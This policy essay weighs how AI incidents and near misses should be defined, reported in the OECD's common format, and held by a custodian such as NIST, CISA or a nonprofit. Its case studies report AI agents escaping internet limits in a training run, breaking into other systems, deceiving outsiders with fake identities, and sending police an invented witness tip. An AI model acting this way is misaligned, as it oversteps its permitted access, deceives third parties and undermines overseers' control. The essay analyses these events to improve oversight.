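The second event happened inside one company, OpenAI. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and they ended the run after two and a half hours, according to OpenAI's technical account as relayed in a Chinese news report, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026). OpenAI considered the event less serious than its earlier ones. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company has since resumed training and barred internet access for its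 frontier models while they train.

The event appears to have harmed nobody, so it did not meet the OECD's definition of an incident. It probably met the definition of a hazard, because a gap in a barrier is a "circumstance" that could plausibly lead to harm. Whether it was a near miss depends on what the agent might have done next. Sending a question to a chatbot is harmless in itself, but OpenAI agents that got online during the summer had broken into Hugging Face.

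Whether the event meets CISA's definition depends on authority. No outsider broke in, and OpenAI owned both the agent and the barrier. But OpenAI had not authorised the connection, and the agent could in principle have used it to send out confidential information. People could disagree in good faith about whether the event qualifies, which is a flaw in a reporting threshold. The control incident definition clearly covers the event.

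Only OpenAI could have reported the incident, because the chatbot's operator probably saw just an ordinary query. But a company that knows about an event may not disclose it. Nolan (2026) found that OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

The table sets the two events against each definition.

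| Definition | Must harm occur? | AISI test, July 2026 | OpenAI training run, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | No, on AISI's findings | No |
| OECD hazard | No, plausible harm is enough | Yes, read generously | Probably |
| Wei and Heim's near miss | No, but it must have been possible | Yes | Borderline |
| CISA's AI cybersecurity incident | No, imminent jeopardy is enough | In part at most | Arguable |
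| Raunak and Cihon's AI-induced incident | Yes | No | No |
| Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | No | Probably | Yes |

### The case for near misses

A system that accepted only reports of harmful events would have missed both of these failures, which are among the most informative AI failures of the year. Most of the reports in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite were of harmless events. They also give an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that rate, an organisation with two harmful events a year would have as many as 600 near misses to learn from.

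Near misses are useful because they often have the same causes as accidents. If the maintainer in the AISI case had been tired and approved the code, the agent's behaviour and the weaknesses in the test would have been the same. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events. The aviation, nuclear, chemical and construction industries all collect reports of near misses.

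Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and the hospital ratios may not carry over. Some of the worst harms might also occur without many small warnings first. A thousand reports of agents posting files in the wrong place would be little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. I still expect near misses to be the best early evidence about agents that exceed their instructions, since developers and evaluators keep finding them.

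### Where to set the threshold

One objection to a low threshold is that the custodian would receive more reports than it could handle. ASRS handles more than 100,000 reports a year, but a person has to write each one. AI monitoring systems can raise alerts automatically, and companies run huge numbers of agents. The AISI agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs. AISI cannot say how often this would happen in other conditions, but even a thousandth of that rate would produce around 80 events per million runs.

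Many reports would also be trivial. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI was right to warn the agency, but a national custodian with thousands of such reports might overlook the one about the fake identities.

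The custodian also has to decide what counts as one event. AISI says the 19 actions it reported were not separate incidents and came mostly from one agent's sustained effort. Depending on the definition, they could be filed as one report, 10 or 19.

Raising the threshold creates a different problem, because companies exploit exemptions and vague wording. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers, faced with unclear rules on safety defects, gave the US road safety regulator misleading answers and denied that problems were safety-related. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the same problems. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

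A clear reporting threshold can be based on an event's outcome, the system's behaviour or a breach of procedure. Wei and Heim do not say which would suit AI best, but a rule based on outcomes would have missed both of the 2026 events. A rule about behaviour, such as an agent deceiving outsiders, would have covered the AISI case, and a rule about procedure, such as an agent exceeding its permitted access, would have covered the OpenAI case.

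For frontier developers and the organisations that test their models, a reporting rule based on behaviour and procedure therefore seems better, because their logs can show both before anyone gets hurt. But a local council that uses AI to screen benefit claims can see who wrongly lost money and probably not why the model failed, so a rule based on outcomes would suit it better.

Reporting in stages would make a low threshold easier to manage. Wei and Heim suggest that organisations could report severe incidents soon after discovering them and add the details later. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with reports on six cases of concerning behaviour, takes a similar approach to the company's own disclosures. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new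 safety incidents*). The company promises to publish clear cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually involving third parties, take longer, but OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

The framework favours disclosure even when OpenAI is unsure how much an incident matters. This low threshold is manageable because OpenAI's own staff screen the incidents. An outside custodian would have to hire people to do this or trust each company to filter its own reports, which would bring back the discretion that worried Dixon and Frase. An OpenAI employee whose case the reviewers reject can take it to senior leadership, but senior leaders may have their own reasons not to disclose it.

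### Flaws as a separate kind of report

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes OpenAI as saying that it was time to set standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". A property in this sense is close to a flaw, which lasts until somebody fixes it, whereas an incident happens on a particular day. Wei and Heim cite work by Longpre and colleagues (2025), among others, as part of a recent interest in disclosing AI flaws.

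Different people often discover flaws and incidents. A user can report that a chatbot gave her dangerous advice, but finding the weakness behind it may take an outside expert or a tester paid to attack the system. Reporting systems in nuclear power and civil aerospace appear to accept both flaws and incidents. Wei and Heim think AI may need a separate channel for flaws, with a form designed for experts. They also warn that reports of flaws could overwhelm a custodian if most were ordinary product complaints.

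Flaw reports are especially useful because they can be made before anything goes wrong. AISI found that it had set up some tasks in its own test wrongly, so that the agents believed they could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, and it had left internet access open, which it says was common practice in tests of frontier models. If another evaluator had reported the danger of that set-up in June, AISI might have changed it. Fixing the tasks alone would not have been enough, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

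Some flaws are easy to fix. After the September event, for example, OpenAI blocked the agent's route out at two layers of protection. A model's readiness to deceive people is much harder to remove, so a custodian might keep a report about it open for years. The seriousness of such a flaw would also be hard to judge until it had caused an incident.

Recording flaws separately from incidents could reduce some of the custodian's workload. If 500 companies reported the same misbehaviour in the same model, the custodian could link all 500 incidents to one flaw and investigate it once. To do this, it would need to collect reports of both flaws and incidents. Under Ross's flaw bill, OpenAI could report the gap in its barrier and AISI could report Mythos 5's willingness to deceive, but the new database would not accept an account of what the agents did.

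## The OECD's common reporting format

A custodian can link several reports to one flaw only if the reports record the same information in a comparable way. In early 2025 the OECD published a standard format, the common reporting framework for AI incidents, written by Perset and colleagues. It has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, and people can use it to report hazards as well as incidents.

The framework is only a data format. The OECD did not create a body to receive reports, nobody has a duty to file one, and the format does not guarantee confidentiality. Perset and colleagues say little about secrecy except that countries should share information without prejudice to laws on privacy, intellectual property and security. Each country would decide who reports, to whom, and what happens next.

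Perset and colleagues want countries to agree on a format now because aligning separate national systems later would be costly and inefficient. But the OECD lets countries adapt the format, which could make their data hard to compare, as happened with the American states' list of serious medical events.

### How the OECD chose the fields

The OECD set up an informal expert group on AI incidents in January 2023 to write definitions and a reporting format, and to build the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which finds incidents in news articles. Its four co-chairs came from the European Commission, NIST, the US AI Safety Institute and the Jožef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research centre. The OECD published the definitions first, in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), and the group discussed the format at four meetings that year. Perset and colleagues thank contributors from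 IBM and Microsoft but name nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. That may be one reason the format suits an outside observer better than a frontier developer.

The candidate fields came from four sources:

- the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, with 37 criteria
- two classification schemes used with the AI Incident Database, with 88 criteria between them
- the OECD's portal for product recalls, with 16 criteria
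- the OECD's own monitor, with 27 criteria

That adds up to 168. Perset and colleagues arrived at 88 candidates, presumably by merging duplicates, and sorted them into eight "dimensions". They kept ten "recurrent" criteria, which appeared in at least three of the four sources. These include the country, the industry and the people affected. They added 19 "complementary" criteria that they thought supplied essential details missing from the first ten, such as technical information and an estimate of the harm. They give no numerical test for these. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a blog post introducing the framework, mentions relevance, frequency and feedback from policymakers and experts, so choosing the 19 was largely a matter of judgement.

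| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Examples of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title, date, country, submitter |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity, type of harm |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Affected groups, effects on human rights |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry, critical infrastructure |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Whether training data played a part |
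| AI model | 15 | 3 | Whether the model played a part, usage rights |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Task, level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce |

Technical detail was cut the most. Only four of the 25 candidates on training data and the model were kept. This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a customer wronged by a chatbot cannot say how the developer trained it. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may want further guidelines for getting information about causes and mitigations from people with privileged access.

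None of the four sources is a confidential reporting system. Two describe events that are mostly already public, one lists recalls that governments have announced, and one classifies AI systems and does not collect reports. A format based on ASRS might have included different fields, such as one for what the person involved believed at the time.

### The seven compulsory fields

A report in the OECD's format must contain:

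- a title
- a description of the incident
- the AI system's link to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- the severity
- the type of harm

The title and description are free text. The submitter chooses one or more answers from a list to describe how the AI system is linked to the incident. The system may have caused the incident directly, contributed to it or failed to act when it should have, as when a fraud detector misses a suspicious payment. The indirect links on the list are overreliance or deliberate misuse, human error by a developer, operator or user, and failure to comply with the law.

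The options for severity are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The options for harm are physical, psychological, reputational, economic, environmental, harm to the public interest or critical infrastructure, and harm to human rights. Both lists include "other", with space for an explanation. Oddly, the format lets a submitter choose several severities, so one event could go into a database as both a hazard and an incident.

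The date, the country, and the names of the AI system and its developer are all optional, so a report could be complete without revealing which company it concerned. This lets a custodian protect companies, but patterns would be hard to find in a database full of unnamed systems.

### Filling in the form for the Philadelphia tip

The false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police is a good test of the format, because Anthropic and the police have both given accounts of it. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test of Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open cases.

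The model filled in the tip form as though it were a witness, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description" and naming a street it had found on the page. The page gave no description of the perpetrator (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit "anything destructive", but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

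The notification email went to the department's spam folder, and nobody there read it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, ended the test that day and told the police on 7 October. The table shows how someone might fill in the main fields, with asterisks marking the required ones.

| Field | Possible entry | How easy is it? |
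|---|---|---|
| Title* | AI model sends police an invented homicide tip | Easy |
| Description* | What the model was doing and what it sent | Easy once Anthropic had explained the test |
| AI system's link* | Direct cause, perhaps with human error | Contestable |
| Submitter information* | Role, email, affiliation, relation to the event | Easy, but may expose the reporter |
| Supporting material* | Public statements, police record, test transcript | Only Anthropic has the transcript |
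| Severity* | Hazard, serious hazard or incident | Contestable |
| Harm type* | Public interest, or "other" | Contestable |
| Date and country | 18 July 2026, United States | Easy |
| System and developer | Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | Only Anthropic knew until October |
| Affected groups | Government, perhaps the general public | Fairly easy |
| Business function | Research and development, or compliance and justice | Contestable |
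| Breadth of deployment | Pilot project, or widespread | Contestable |
| Link to training data or model | Something in training may have encouraged it | Only Anthropic could investigate |
| Action taken | Test ended, further checks added | Only Anthropic knew at first |
| Steps to reproduce | Instructions, web page and tool settings | Only Anthropic |

Nobody could have filed a useful report until 28 September. A police officer who opened the spam folder in July would have found a vague tip with no name or contact details, and no sign that an AI had written it. The officer would not have known there was an AI incident to report, and could not have filled in the compulsory field on the AI system's link to the incident. For the next nine days, only people at Anthropic could have filed a useful report.

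People who knew all the facts could still disagree about how the AI system was linked to the incident. "Direct cause" is the obvious answer, because Perset and colleagues define it as a malfunction or erroneous output that is the primary reason for the incident. The format also has a category for human error, which includes incorrect configuration and inadequate monitoring. Anthropic ran the model on live websites with instructions that allowed it to submit forms, and then took 72 days to notice the tip. An accurate report would probably tick both boxes, but an employee filing on Anthropic's behalf might be tempted to leave human error blank.

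The fields on the model's role are hard even for Anthropic to fill in. The company attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. That does not explain the tip very well, since no rule barred the model from submitting forms. Novaknown also quotes Anthropic's view that the model seemed only to be producing example content. These explanations differ, and a short-answer field would not help anyone choose between them.

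Some optional fields are awkward to fill in because the format seems designed for deployed products. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a commercial model, but this was an internal test, so both "pilot project" and "widespread deployment" are defensible. Similarly, the business function could be Anthropic's research or the police's investigations. If two reporters chose differently, someone searching the database for AI problems in policing might find only one of their reports.

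### How severe was it?

Severity is the most contestable field. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its cases as having minimal real-world impact and being much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents the company had disclosed earlier. In the statement that Novaknown quotes, the police credited their own safeguards with limiting the damage but still considered it serious that an AI system had presented something it made up as information from a person who knew about a killing.

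Under the OECD's definitions, the tip is probably a "hazard", since it misled nobody. A false sighting could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person, but this one was too vague to give them much to work with, which is a reason not to call it a serious hazard. Someone could argue that it was an "incident" because it entered the records of a real murder case and added to a grieving family's distress once the news came out. That seems a stretch, though the definition does include indirect harm.

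Anthropic and the police may agree on the facts. Anthropic was mostly describing what happened, while the police were also considering what an AI system had done and might do again. The format uses a single list to record both whether harm occurred and how bad it was or could have been. Separate fields for actual harm and the worst plausible harm would record more information and give people less to argue about.

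The compulsory harm type is also a problem for near misses because it has no option for "none". The reporter has to name a harm that did not happen or write an explanation under "other". "Public interest" is the closest fit here, but another reporter might choose "reputational" or "psychological" with the victim's family in mind. Any later count of reports by harm type would include these guesses.

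The format also doesn't capture the delay, which angered the police most. It has a field for the date of the first known occurrence but none for when the company discovered the event or when it told those affected. The police did not learn of the tip until 81 days after the model sent it. A reporter could mention that in the description, but free text makes it hard to compare how quickly different companies find and disclose incidents. Two more date fields would fix this and help any regulator that imposes a reporting deadline.

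### Reporters who need to stay unnamed

The format requires information about the submitter, although this was not among the ten criteria that recurred across the OECD's sources. It lists the submitter's role, email address, affiliation, kind of group and relation to the incident. One option for the relation is "I work in or am affiliated to the organisation that developed or provided" the system. The format has no separate item for the submitter's name, but an engineer's role, employer and email address would usually be enough to identify her.

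These details help maintain the quality of reports while letting anyone submit one, as Perset and colleagues want. A custodian can ask follow-up questions, as ASRS does, only if it can contact the reporter. It also matters whether the reporter saw the test or only read about it.

The format can work with confidential reports, because a custodian could collect the email address without sharing it. As written, it does not work with anonymous reports, because someone who used a throwaway address would still have to give a role and an affiliation or leave a compulsory field partly empty.

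The requirement for supporting material is a less obvious obstacle. A link to an article is enough when an event has been in the news, but an Anthropic employee who wanted to report the Philadelphia tip in early October, before it was public, would have had no article to link to. The best evidence was the test transcript, and uploading a copy could have exposed her if only a few people had opened it. The field also accepts free text, so a custodian could treat a written explanation as enough. Otherwise, the rule makes it easier to report events that are already public, which least need a confidential channel.

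Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to adapt the format to their circumstances, for example by making more fields compulsory. They don't say whether a system could make fewer fields compulsory, but the paper doesn't forbid it and the format isn't binding. A custodian could reasonably keep the field for the reporter's relation to the incident, which is useful to everyone, and make the contact details optional. Its records would still be comparable with those of other systems.

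It would also have to decide which fields to share. The format does not separate information meant only for the custodian from information meant for the public, and it has no field in which a reporter could limit who sees the report. If one country sent another a complete record, the recipient would get the reporter's email address along with the description of the harm, so the sender would need to remove the address first.

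### The monitor still depends on the news

The OECD planned to test the format by letting people submit reports to its monitor, but there is no sign that open submissions have begun. A September 2025 version of the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the submission process as still in development. A year later, the OECD was still presenting the monitor as a beta version of an automated tracker of media coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also analyses only media reports.

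For now, language models fill in parts of the format from news stories. The process starts with Event Registry, a service that handles over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way. If most articles about an event get a different label from the event, the event takes their label.

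Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write a summary and fill in details such as the country, industry, type of harm and affected groups. Finally, the system compares the new event with the ten most similar ones in the monitor to avoid duplicates. It gathers articles for only four days after an event, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. The methodology page gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards recorded each day, around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another.

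This works for fields that a journalist would cover anyway, and the monitor's search page already lets users filter events by several of them, including the system's task and level of autonomy. It cannot work for steps to reproduce an incident, or for the role of training data, unless someone at the developer has told the press. It also could not have picked up the Philadelphia tip until the story broke on 9 October, almost 12 weeks after the event. Anthropic's report did not name the police department, which then identified itself. The company says it withheld the organisations' names to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and because they had asked it to.

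The OECD acknowledges on its *AI Incidents* page that the monitor is "not the final product" and that many incidents never become public. It also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would improve the evidence on harms that had led to a dispute but add little about near misses. Without submissions, nobody knows how many people would abandon the form at the questions about who they are.

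### Who uses the format

No country appears to have announced that it uses the format. The OECD's register of AI policies has an entry for it, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025). The entry lists the framework as active and non-binding and leaves the field for participating countries blank, but it dates from July 2025 and may be out of date. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test the format, but a government has little use for the format until it has a body to receive reports. Croxton and Robusto based their American hub on the OECD's definitions, but they wrote before the OECD published the format.

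The format is separate from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which the OECD also runs and which began operating at about the same time. Under the G7 framework, companies and other organisations voluntarily publish reports on how they manage AI risks, measured against a code of conduct. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, from November 2026, counts 31 reports submitted between June and September under a second version of the framework, after 25 in 2025.

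Incident management falls under one of the G7 framework's seven themes, but reports under that framework describe an organisation's practices. A developer might use a G7 report to explain how it searches its test logs for unintended actions, and the common format to report a specific action that the search found. Perset and colleagues say that understanding how their format aligns with the G7's would encourage more people to use it. It would be useful if readers could check a company's account of its procedures against the incidents it had reported, but the company would have to let the public see which incidents were its own.

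## Who should receive and hold the reports

A government that adopted the OECD's format would still have to decide who receives the completed forms. Most American proposals follow aviation and choose an agency that doesn't regulate anyone. The reasoning goes like this:

1. People who know about a mistake fear punishment, so they keep quiet.
2. They trust a body that cannot punish them more than one that can.
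3. If they trust the body, they will report to it.
4. The custodian should therefore not be a regulator.

The FAA started its own aviation safety reporting programme on 30 April 1975 and agreed on 15 August to hand the work to NASA, according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002, the FAA realised that its power to punish would discourage people from using a system it ran itself. Neither account includes figures for the few months when the FAA was in charge, so the handover is better evidence of what the FAA believed than of how much difference NASA made.

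### Testing the aviation argument

There is good evidence that reporters fear punishment, and Wei and Heim add that this fear persists even in anonymous systems. So having a safer custodian hold the reports may not help much if people don't believe it is safe.

People who report incidents also face different threats in AI than in aviation. A pilot needs a licence from the FAA, so keeping her report away from the FAA removes a large threat to her career. An AI engineer needs no federal licence and probably worries more about her employer, which worries about lawsuits, customers and the press. Sending the report to a non-regulator doesn't address those concerns unless the law also limits how everyone else can use it.

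Pilots had other reasons to trust NASA besides its lack of power. Connell, a former ASRS director, told the pilots' association AOPA it mattered that the rules named NASA as the recipient rather than just any third party outside the FAA. An advisory committee from across the industry helped design the system, and its members promoted it within their unions. The FAA states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. A new AI custodian would have no such record, and AI companies have almost no unions to vouch for it.

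Trust does not always bring reports, either. Some railway companies left their version of ASRS because they found it ineffective, which is a different problem from distrust. Only the FAA can waive penalties for pilots, since NASA imposes none. In the law review article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun asked whether this immunity was the vital provision. Aviation has had both the waiver and the independent custodian for decades, so the number of reports cannot show whether it was.

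Regulators can also take part in voluntary reporting without deterring everyone from reporting. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for aviation workers. In one type, pilots report to their own airline, and the FAA gives them limited immunity under an agreement with the airline and the union.

The argument therefore supports a non-regulator as the default holder of voluntary reports. But ASRS works partly because the agency that does have power over reporters has made a binding promise, not just because the custodian lacks that power. Giving the reports to NIST while leaving prosecutors free to use them would copy the custodian arrangement, which is the easier part, without the promise.

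Even ASRS makes exceptions to that promise. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached. An AI custodian with the same rule would have to decide whether a report of an agent breaking into another company's computers is a report of a crime, as it probably would be if a person had done so deliberately. If the custodian interpreted "crime" broadly, it would have had to send the most valuable reports of 2026 to prosecutors.

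### Does the case for NIST still hold?

Croxton and colleagues compared NIST to NASA in 2024, since neither agency enforces rules against the people who would report to it. An executive order from President Biden had also put NIST in charge of guidance on testing AI systems, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CISA already ran several incident reporting systems, but Croxton and colleagues doubted its expertise outside cybersecurity.

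NIST's AI centre has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for national security risks and helps to write guidelines. Its listed duties do not include incident reporting, although NIST is one of the three agencies with which developers can share control incidents under the October guidance.

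The centre has become more technically capable since 2024. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. ExecutiveGov reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that its agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. The centre still produces guidance too. On 24 November NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a draft about measuring the extra ability that AI gives its users.

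The centre's independence looks much worse. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The Commerce Secretary had already invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. The centre has no permanent director, after one lost the job within days and the next resigned within months. It has also stopped publishing its assessments of how safely AI systems perform. For a body that holds confidential reports, distance from the president matters more than the extra money and influence that closeness might bring.

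The centre's budget is also a problem. It gets $10 million a year, and the proposed reporting hub would cost $10–25 million, at least as much as everything the centre does now. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself stop the White House from getting access to its files.

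NIST still cannot punish anyone, but it now works with officials who can. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House task force's warning to AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Emil Michael, the official designing its reporting process, has vowed to use export controls and other tools against companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. A company's lawyer would surely ask whether NIST would share the company's report with other officials.

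The argument against CISA has also weakened. CAISSI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so a report about a discriminatory hiring tool would fit no better there than at CISA. Many of the worst known failures of 2026 involved agents breaking into computer systems, and CISA specializes in computer security. NIST is probably still the better choice for a broad hub, particularly if Congress placed the hub beside the National Vulnerability Database instead of inside CAISSI and barred other agencies from demanding the hub's files. Without those safeguards, the comparison between NIST and NASA no longer works well.

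### The other candidates

**A national AI security institute** would understand the reports best. Britain's AISI has roughly eight times CAISSI's budget and no regulatory powers. But the attack on the open-source project in July happened during one of AISI's own tests. An institute that runs dangerous tests will sometimes have to report its own incidents, and another body should receive those reports. CAISSI has the same conflict of interest, because developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

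**A federally funded research centre** belongs to an outside organisation but works for the government. The MITRE Corporation runs one such centre with CISA funding, and it already maintains the main public list of software vulnerabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre for AI under the Commerce Department. It would have technical depth and more flexibility than an ordinary agency. But the agenda it would support includes enforcing export controls, so it would need a strict barrier between that work and any confidential reports.

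**A nonprofit** can stay independent of both the White House and the companies. The AI Incident Database has never had much support from industry or government, but a nonprofit could win more. Wei and Heim give the example of the National Performance of Dams Program, whose directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. It would be difficult to fund a nonprofit year after year and to persuade companies that it could protect their reports from hackers and subpoenas.

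**An industry body** would have the easiest access to people who know how AI systems work. NASA says that in schemes airlines run for their own staff, fear of liability distorts investigations, staff hold back when reporting, and companies may suppress unflattering findings. The lessons also stay inside the company unless it shares them. A body covering several AI developers would spread the lessons further, though perhaps not to the hospitals and banks that use their models.

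The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate as things stand in late 2026.

| Candidate | Independence | Technical skill | Protecting secrets | Stable funding | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | No enforcement role, but growing White House influence | Strong on testing and vulnerabilities | Good, if a statute limits sharing | Small budget | Guidance only |
| CISA | Part of a security department | Strong on cyberattacks, weaker elsewhere | Experienced | Depends on Congress | Can warn and coordinate |
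| AI security institute | Government body; may have to report on itself | Very strong | Good | Strong in Britain, weak in the US | Little beyond testing and advice |
| Federally funded research centre | Depends on its sponsor | Potentially strong | Good | Depends on its sponsor | None of its own |
| Nonprofit | High, depending on donors | Varies | Unproven | Weak | None |
| Industry body | Low | Strong | Good against outsiders | Depends on members | Only over members |

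CAISSI and an industry body both deal mostly with large developers, but Matias and Zhang point out that serious failures may come from elsewhere. The table does not show this gap. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a worm like that escaped, no frontier developer would have the logs. The owners of the infected machines would notice first, and they are unlikely to have a contact at either body.

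### The case for a regulator

A regulator can require a company to explain an incident, while other bodies can only ask. If Anthropic had reported the false Philadelphia tip to a voluntary hub, the staff could have asked why it took 72 days to notice, but Anthropic would not have had to answer. A regulator with the right powers could have demanded the logs and ordered Anthropic to check them sooner in future. ASRS can rely on the FAA to fix the problems its reports reveal. AI has no comparable federal regulator, so if a custodian issued a warning, nobody might be responsible for acting on it.

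Wei and Heim cite evidence that products become safer when members of the public can report to a regulator, especially one that can take enforcement action. Regulators can also get information by requiring companies to report. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database come from medical device manufacturers that are legally required to submit them. A company that is afraid to report will still do so if it is more afraid of the consequences of staying silent, although it may disclose only the legal minimum.

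Someone who accuses her employer of breaking the law also needs a body that can act on the accusation. NASA (2017) says explicitly that ASRS is neither a whistleblowing nor an enforcement system.

A collaborative custodian also risks regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Wei and Heim note that the FAA's voluntary programmes created a very close relationship with airlines, and that a similar relationship in AI might raise this concern. CAISI is already exposed to this risk. It depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. OpenAI has also lobbied for it to get more money and support. None of this proves capture, and a company might have good reasons to want a better-funded tester. But a custodian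 has an incentive to avoid awkward questions if asking them could end its access to models.

Wei and Heim suggest that some regulators may avoid soliciting reports because a long list of failures reflects badly on the agency that was meant to prevent them. Moving the reports from a non-regulator to a regulator therefore does not solve the problem of capture. It would probably help more to publish de-identified findings that outsiders can check, and to give researchers and consumer groups seats on the advisory committee alongside the companies.

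Investigation can also be separate from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board has no regulatory authority, yet companies take part in its investigations, partly to gain access to what it learns. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November proposal for a review board covering AI. Such a board could study the few worst events while a less public body collected reports of near misses. That division seems more promising than having one agency both receive confidential reports and investigate.

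### One intake point or many

If several bodies hold the reports, an organization might have to fill out several forms for the same event. A single intake point like the Coast Guard's would avoid this. For example, a hospital whose triage system was tampered with would not have to choose between a health regulator, a civil rights office and CISA.

American agencies wrote their own cybersecurity reporting rules, so banks and credit unions ended up with different deadlines. AI reporting has started to fragment in the same way. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) covers the task force's demand for immediate disclosure, and the October guidance adds three agencies to the list of recipients. A company whose agent misused a federal website might reasonably contact all of them, plus the agency that owned the site.

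Several reporting channels can catch more incidents than one channel can. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others also supplied some. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that other sources had also reported. Those duplicates were useful because someone had combined them.

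An AI incident reporting system could get most of both benefits with a single intake point and different forms for engineers, companies and the public, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Routing is the difficult part, because if a confidential report could pass automatically to an enforcement agency, the reporter would in effect be reporting to that agency. The system would need to tell reporters who might receive a report before they send it, and ask for their consent before passing it to an enforcer. Storing all the reports in one place would also attract hackers, so the intake point might do better to pass on technical details without keeping a copy.

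Most ordinary users would never find a national custodian of incident reports. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. To learn about harm to users, the custodian would have to get their complaints from the companies that received them.

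## What confidentiality would protect

Any custodian, whether NIST, a nonprofit or a regulator, would probably promise to keep reports confidential, but that could mean several different things. For example, a custodian might withhold an engineer's name from everyone but still give her account of the failure to a prosecutor building a case against her employer.

### Five separate promises

Before filing a report, someone would want to know:

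- who will learn her identity
- who will see what she wrote
- whether regulators can use it against her or her company
- whether a court order or a public-records request can make the custodian release it
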